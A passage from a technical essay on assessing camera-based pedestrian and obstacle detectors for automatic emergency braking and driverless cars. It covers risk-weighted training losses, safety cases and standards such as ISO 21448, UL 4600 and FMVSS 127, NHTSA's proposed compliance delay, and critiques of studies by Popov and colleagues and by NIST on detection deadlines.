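Another approach keeps the ordinary pictures and gives dangerous misses more weight. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, started from focal loss, a common choice for training detectors. If p is the network's confidence in the right answer, focal loss is proportional to

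−(1 − p)² log p.

The factor (1 − p)² reduces the weight of examples the network already gets right. Lyssenko and colleagues changed the exponent from 2 to 2 − κ, where κ is a risk score between 0 and 1 for each pedestrian. Two thirds of κ comes from the earliest time the pedestrian and the car could meet, and one third from the distance between them. For a pedestrian with no risk (κ = 0), the loss is unchanged.

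They trained two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, and tested them on pedestrians within 20 metres whom the car could reach in less than 1.7 seconds. Recall rose from 88.1 to 90.6 per cent for RetinaNet and from 91.8 to 95.0 per cent for FCOS, with almost no change in average precision over all pedestrians. But the test set contained only 159 such pedestrians, so RetinaNet detected four more and FCOS five more. A version that used distance alone had the same recall for these pedestrians, which suggests that the more elaborate estimate of risk added little.

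The formula may be part of the reason. Changing the exponent multiplies the loss by 1/(1 − p)^κ. For a pedestrian at the highest risk, this makes the loss ten times larger if the network already detects them with 90 per cent confidence, but only 11 per cent larger if the confidence is 10 per cent, which is the dangerous case.

Liao and colleagues have since built a loss from the matching rule they used for the roadside system. It weights each part of an object by the inverse square or inverse fourth power of its distance from the car. With the fourth power, the near end of a 4.5-metre car centred 10 metres ahead has about six times the weight of the far end. At 80 metres the ratio is only 1.25, so the loss mainly improves how close objects are placed.

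They added it to the training of SparseDrive, a network that both detects objects and plans the car's path. The collision rate fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, averaged over ten training runs, while the nuScenes Detection Score dropped from 52.4 to 51.5. The lower collision rate is better evidence than a gain in recall because it concerns the planned path. However, the objection to recorded drives still applies, because the collision rate comes from nuScenes recordings, in which the other vehicles do not respond to the plan and the car never drives it.

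### The danger of training for one controller

An engineer could go further and use the region of uncertainty as the weight, so that training penalizes only misses inside the region. The region would still be valid after retraining, but not after a change to the brakes, the radar or the controller.

In the worked example, the region is empty below 66 km/h on a dry road, so an engineer who trained the network only on errors inside it would leave out almost every picture of a town street. Suppose the car then drives through a town at 54 km/h in the rain, and the network misses a stationary car 50 metres ahead because its training left out such scenes. The radar detects the stationary car at 30 metres, too late to prevent a collision at 24 km/h. The same could happen on a dry road if a manufacturer fitted the detector to a van with weaker brakes.

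The score would not reveal the problem if it used the same region as the training. Mori and colleagues make the related point that when a test relies on a particular planner, its results hold only for that planner. Their own estimate avoids this, but it treats objects hundreds of metres away as relevant. Training with weights that cover nearly everything hardly differs from ordinary training.

A compromise is to combine the regions for several controllers, braking strengths and road surfaces, and to keep some weight on all other errors, as Lyssenko and colleagues do for pedestrians at no risk. The engineer can then test the detector with a controller that was not used to set the weights. If the detector causes many more crashes with that controller than an ordinarily trained detector does, the training has fitted it too closely to the original car.

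## What can these regions contribute to a vehicle's safety assessment?

After engineers have chosen and trained a detector, someone has to decide whether the whole car is safe enough to sell. They can base that decision on a safety case, a written argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step.

Road driving alone can't supply enough evidence of a vehicle's safety. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025), an automated car that matched the average German driver would have fewer than one accident in 100,000 hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 hours without an accident. That is 34 years of non-stop driving for one car, and the next software update could make the result out of date. A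 map of the region of uncertainty can reduce the amount of testing, because it shows which situations need evidence about the detector.

### Limits, requirements and gaps in the testing

A safety case has to state the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called the operational design domain. In the worked example, no detector can make 30 m/s on a wet road safe, so a driverless car would have to slow down. An emergency braking system can't stop the driver from going too fast, so its safety case has to state that it will soften some impacts but not prevent them.

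The map also helps set a requirement for the detector. Suppose a driverless car meets one stationary obstacle an hour, and one in ten of these encounters lies in the region of uncertainty. If collisions caused by misses must stay below one in 100,000 hours, the detector may miss its deadline in at most one in 10,000 encounters in the region. Without the map, the engineer would have to apply a limit of one in 100,000 to all encounters. The map reduces the number of faultless test approaches needed for 95 per cent confidence from about 300,000 to 30,000, provided the 30,000 are a fair sample of the encounters in the region.

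The remaining use of these regions is to justify leaving some cases untested. In the example, the engineer can leave out pictures of dry-road approaches below 18.3 m/s because the radar stops the car whatever the camera reports. An assessor can check that reason more easily than a claim that the test pictures were "representative". The reason still depends on the monotonicity condition and a working radar.

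### What the standards ask for

The older standard for electronic systems in cars, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A detector that misses a car in low sun may have no fault. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by insufficient performance, as in this example, or by foreseeable misuse. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer looks for triggering conditions, such as low sun, changes the design to address known hazardous scenarios, and tests for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptably low.

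A map of the region would help with the known scenarios. In the worked example, low sun that blinds the camera is harmless at 12 m/s on a dry road but can cause a crash at 25 m/s. The map is much less useful for unknown scenarios, because it covers only what the engineer put into the model. For example, a mattress on the road that reflects radar poorly could cause a crash well inside U⁻.

UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires developers to write a safety case that addresses a list of topics, and to have it independently assessed. They must also keep checking after release that the assumptions in the case hold. The standard doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe road tests. It doesn't cover automatic emergency braking in a car with a human driver, although a manufacturer could use the same method.

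Neither standard mentions regions of uncertainty by name, and no published safety case appears to do so either. An engineer using a map of them would have to present it as supporting evidence and persuade the assessor that the method is sound. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, so a car may go on sale without a regulator reviewing the argument. NHTSA proposed a programme for evaluating automated vehicles but withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

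### The safety-envelope argument

A safety envelope is a set of states from which a simple action, usually full braking, is enough to avoid a collision. A small program checks the car's speed and distance and brakes when the car reaches the edge of the envelope. The main driving software can then be as complicated as its designers like, because the safety argument depends only on the checking program, its sensors and the brakes.

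An emergency brake works in much the same way, with a human driver in place of the complicated software. The edge of the envelope is the point where the distance to the obstacle equals the stopping distance. If the system misses an obstacle, a driver who hasn't come to rely on it is no worse off than in a car without it. Designers can therefore accept some misses to keep false alarms rare. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so the same miss rate would cause more collisions. Even with a driver, the system's misses and the driver's aren't independent, because fog hides a stopped car from both the camera and the driver.

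The safety argument is incomplete where the checking program gets its distance from a learned detector. In the worked example, the radar supplies the distance in time on a dry road below 18.3 m/s, so the argument is complete there. Above that speed the car needs the camera, so the safety of the simple checking program again depends on a neural network. The region of uncertainty marks the situations where this happens, and the engineer has to add evidence about the network's misses in those situations.

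### A rule made of fixed tests

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which NHTSA adopted in 2024, sets performance tests rather than requiring a safety case. It applies to new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must also engage before an imminent collision at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian, but the no-contact tests cover only lower speeds.

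In the tests above 50 mph, the driver also brakes, but not hard enough to avoid the collision, so the system has to supply the rest of the braking. There are also two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system must not add more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of braking in either test.

The table shows how far ahead the car from the worked example would need to detect a stationary obstacle to stop without the driver's help. The distances are based on a half-second delay and a deceleration of 8 m/s² on a dry road, 7 m/s² with a heavy load and 4 m/s² in the wet.

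| Speed | Dry | Dry, heavy load | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 35 m | 39 m | 61 m |
| 50 mph | 42 m | 46 m | 73 m |
| 62 mph | 62 m | 69 m | 110 m |
| 90 mph | 121 m | 136 m | 222 m |

The example's 30-metre radar is enough on its own up to 41 mph. Below that speed, a car with that radar could pass every test against a stationary vehicle with its camera covered, so passing them provides no evidence about the detector. The tests between 41 and 62 mph are the informative ones. At 90 mph the car needs slightly more than its camera's 120-metre range to stop, so even a perfect detector would not prevent the collision.

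### The proposed delay

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small-volume manufacturers from September 2030 to September 2032. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after publication. The 2029 date stands unless the agency issues a final rule changing it, although the agency's announcement is titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

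NHTSA based the proposal partly on preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency adds in the notice, which Land Line quotes, that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles. It is also asking for data on false braking.

The carmakers want more than a delay. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked for changes soon after the rule came out. The agency clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in a test with a hidden pedestrian, but denied the other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The group went to court in January 2025, calling the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent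 d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, says that the group's head, John Bozzella, welcomed the proposal but warned that without substantial changes the standard would make cars behave erratically.

Safety groups, including the National Consumers League (2026), have criticised the delay. In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president, Cathy Chase, calls it unnecessary. She points out that the industry had more than five years to comply and that 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of AEB. She also finds it odd to delay the rule while the government speeds up the approval of driverless cars, which use automatic braking too. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at an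 annual cost of $354 million.

Chase's 90 per cent is weak evidence that carmakers can meet the standard, because a system that avoids a collision at 30 mph may fail at 62. The carmakers' worry about erratic braking has some basis. To stop from 62 mph, the car in the example must commit to braking 2.2 seconds before it would reach the obstacle, compared with 1.3 seconds at 30 mph. With 2.2 seconds left, many drivers can still steer round the obstacle and may be about to do so. But this objection is weaker for the fastest tests, because the driver in those tests is already braking and so has shown what they intend.

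NHTSA's announcement gives no failure rates and doesn't separate the possible causes. If a car hits the target at night because its detector found the target too late, two more years of work on the detector could help. But if the detector found the target in time and the controller withheld braking to avoid false alarms, better training alone will not fix the problem. The agency could distinguish these cases by asking manufacturers for the distance at first detection in each failed test and comparing it with the stopping distance.

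### What fixed tests miss

A standard test has to be repeatable, so it uses a dry road and the same artificial target every time. Suppose the car in the example detects the target at 45 metres in the 50 mph test, stops with 3 metres to spare and passes. The test samples only one point, and the heavy load or the wet road moves the border past it. Even if the car again detected the target at 45 metres, it would hit it at 16 km/h with the heavy load and at 54 km/h on the wet road.

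Running a test only a few times also leaves a wide range of possible failure rates. After 20 successful runs, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below 14 per cent, and only for that target in that light. The two false-activation tests have the same weakness. They don't include the overpass shadows and guardrails that truck drivers mention in their complaints.

An engineer with a map would add tests closer to the border. If a stationary car is in plain view from 110 metres, a detector working at 30 frames per second has about 92 frames to find it before the deadline at 50 mph. If a van ahead changes lane and reveals the stationary car at 50 metres, the detector has about 11. Both situations are in the region of uncertainty, but the second is much harder. Regulators can't test every such case, so it makes sense for them to use fixed tests as a minimum and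 ask the manufacturer for evidence about the rest of the region.

### How often does a miss matter?

A safety case also requires an estimate of how often the car is in the region, which the map doesn't show. Popov and colleagues estimated how much missed hazards contribute to accidents in different kinds of driving. Their model divides driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections (free driving), whether it is going faster than 15 m/s, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. The car moves randomly between these states, at rates taken from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads.

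They first assumed that the car always responds correctly to a hazard it detects in time but misses one hazard in 1,000. They counted an accident as serious if the car was going faster than 15 m/s. After 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of non-stop driving, the probability of a serious accident was about 0.1 per cent, and that of a minor one was 0.12 per cent. With one miss in 10,000, both probabilities were about ten times lower.

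For serious accidents, misses during free driving mattered more than misses at intersections, but at low speed misses at intersections mattered more. Popov and colleagues conclude that a developer should improve perception first for fast free driving, then for fast driving through intersections, then for slow driving through intersections, and last for slow free driving.

The miss probability was the same in every state, so this ranking mostly reflects how often the car meets hazards in each state and for how long. A detector that performs worse at busy intersections could change the ranking.

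The rates of movement between states are a bigger problem. In the recordings, cars driving fast through an intersection without braking left that state 3,111 times, but only twice by starting to brake while still fast and in the intersection. The model gives this change a rate of 1,800 an hour, higher than any other way out of the state, apparently because the two cars took only about two seconds to make it. If the ways out compete in proportion to their rates, as the paper's appendix suggests, this change accounts for about 25 per cent of exits in the model, compared with 0.06 per cent in the recordings. The error exaggerates the danger at intersections, so the finding that free driving matters more at high speed probably still holds, but the order at low speed is less certain.

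A further set of calculations assumed perfect perception but occasional failures in the software that chooses the car's response. Even at a very low failure rate, the probability of an accident over 9,100 hours exceeded 3 per cent. This result isn't directly comparable with those for perception, because one assumption is a failure rate over time and the other is a chance of failure per hazard. It is still a reason not to devote most of a safety case to a map of detector errors.

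### Stop signs at 10 and 25 mph

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured where a vehicle detects a stop sign too late to stop for it. Automatic emergency brakes don't normally respond to stop signs, but they also depend on detection early enough to stop the vehicle.

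They ran five general-purpose detectors on the same pictures and averaged their confidence that a stop sign was present. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car was within its stopping distance, and it could not fall below 0.75 afterwards. They call the part of the chart that meets both conditions the "safety quadrant". This requirement resembles the detection deadline described earlier, but it lacks a pessimistic analysis to show where another sensor would make the detector's answer irrelevant.

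The first set of simulations combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenarios. Another 1,056 used harsher weather and altered signs. Among the weather conditions, fog and low sun did the most harm. A parked ambulance that partly hid the sign was enough to cause a failure in clear weather. At 30 mph the stopping distance was 25.55 metres, but the detector's average confidence at that distance was almost zero and reached 0.75 only at about 13.5 metres.

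Vassilev and colleagues then drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of the sign. A human kept control throughout.

| | 10 mph | 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance used | 6 m | 19 m |
| Confidence first reaches 0.75 | at 28 m | at about 13 m |
| Confidence at the stopping distance | above 0.75 | about zero |
| Later drop | to 0.15 at about 10 m | none |

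They describe both runs as unsafe, but the failures differ. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the deadline had passed. At 10 mph, confidence recovered at about 7 metres, just before the deadline, so a car that braked on the latest reading alone could still have stopped. The drop in confidence would be dangerous in a car with a lockout like the one in the earlier example.

The result at 25 mph also depends on the assumed reaction time of one second. With the half-second delay and 8 m/s² deceleration from the worked example, the car would stop in 13.4 metres, almost exactly at the sign.

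The two runs don't show that higher speed made detection worse. Apart from motion blur, a picture taken 25 metres from the sign is nearly the same at either speed, so the person may have hidden more of the sign in the second run. The threshold is also strict, because if one of the five detectors misses the sign completely, the other four need an average confidence of 0.94 to reach the threshold. The study gives better support for the claim that obstructions can delay detection past the deadline than for any estimate of how often this happens.

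### What an assessor would need to see

An assessor should first check whether the simulated borders match the real car. This is easier than checking the detector, because neither border depends on camera images. For the pessimistic border, a test team can cover the camera and drive at a soft target at speeds above and below 18.3 m/s. For the optimistic border, they can use satellite positioning to give the controller the target's true position. If the car stops up to a metre farther along than the simulation predicts, the engineer should subtract a metre from the radar's range, which lowers the pessimistic border to 17.9 m/s.

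Simulated images need separate validation. Vassilev and colleagues note that the simulator they used, CARLA, isn't photorealistic, simplifies the weather and leaves out the motion blur of a real camera. Simulated images can help find weaknesses in the detector, but a miss rate for the safety case should come from real recordings.

The assessor also needs the bounds in writing, including the range of braking strengths and loads, the spacing of the simulated points, and the reason for believing that the monotonicity condition holds. If the engineer can't give that reason, the map should use one of the more cautious bounds described earlier. False alarms need a separate map.

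A software update can make part of this evidence out of date, and which part depends on what changed.

| Change | Borders of the region | Evidence about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | still valid | measure again |
| New braking thresholds | calculate again | check against the new deadlines |
| New radar software | calculate again | still valid if the camera works alone |
| Different tyres or brakes | calculate again | check against the new deadlines |
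| Different camera | calculate again if its range changes | record again |

A manufacturer can feasibly recalculate the borders for every release. Collecting 30,000 real approaches is expensive, but a retrained detector may not need new ones. The detector doesn't affect the car's motion before it first detects the obstacle, unless a false alarm has already made the car brake. Engineers can therefore run the new network on the old recordings and note where it first detects each obstacle. They should keep some recordings out of training and tuning, because a detector trained or tuned on the test approaches will meet the deadline more often in the test than on the road.
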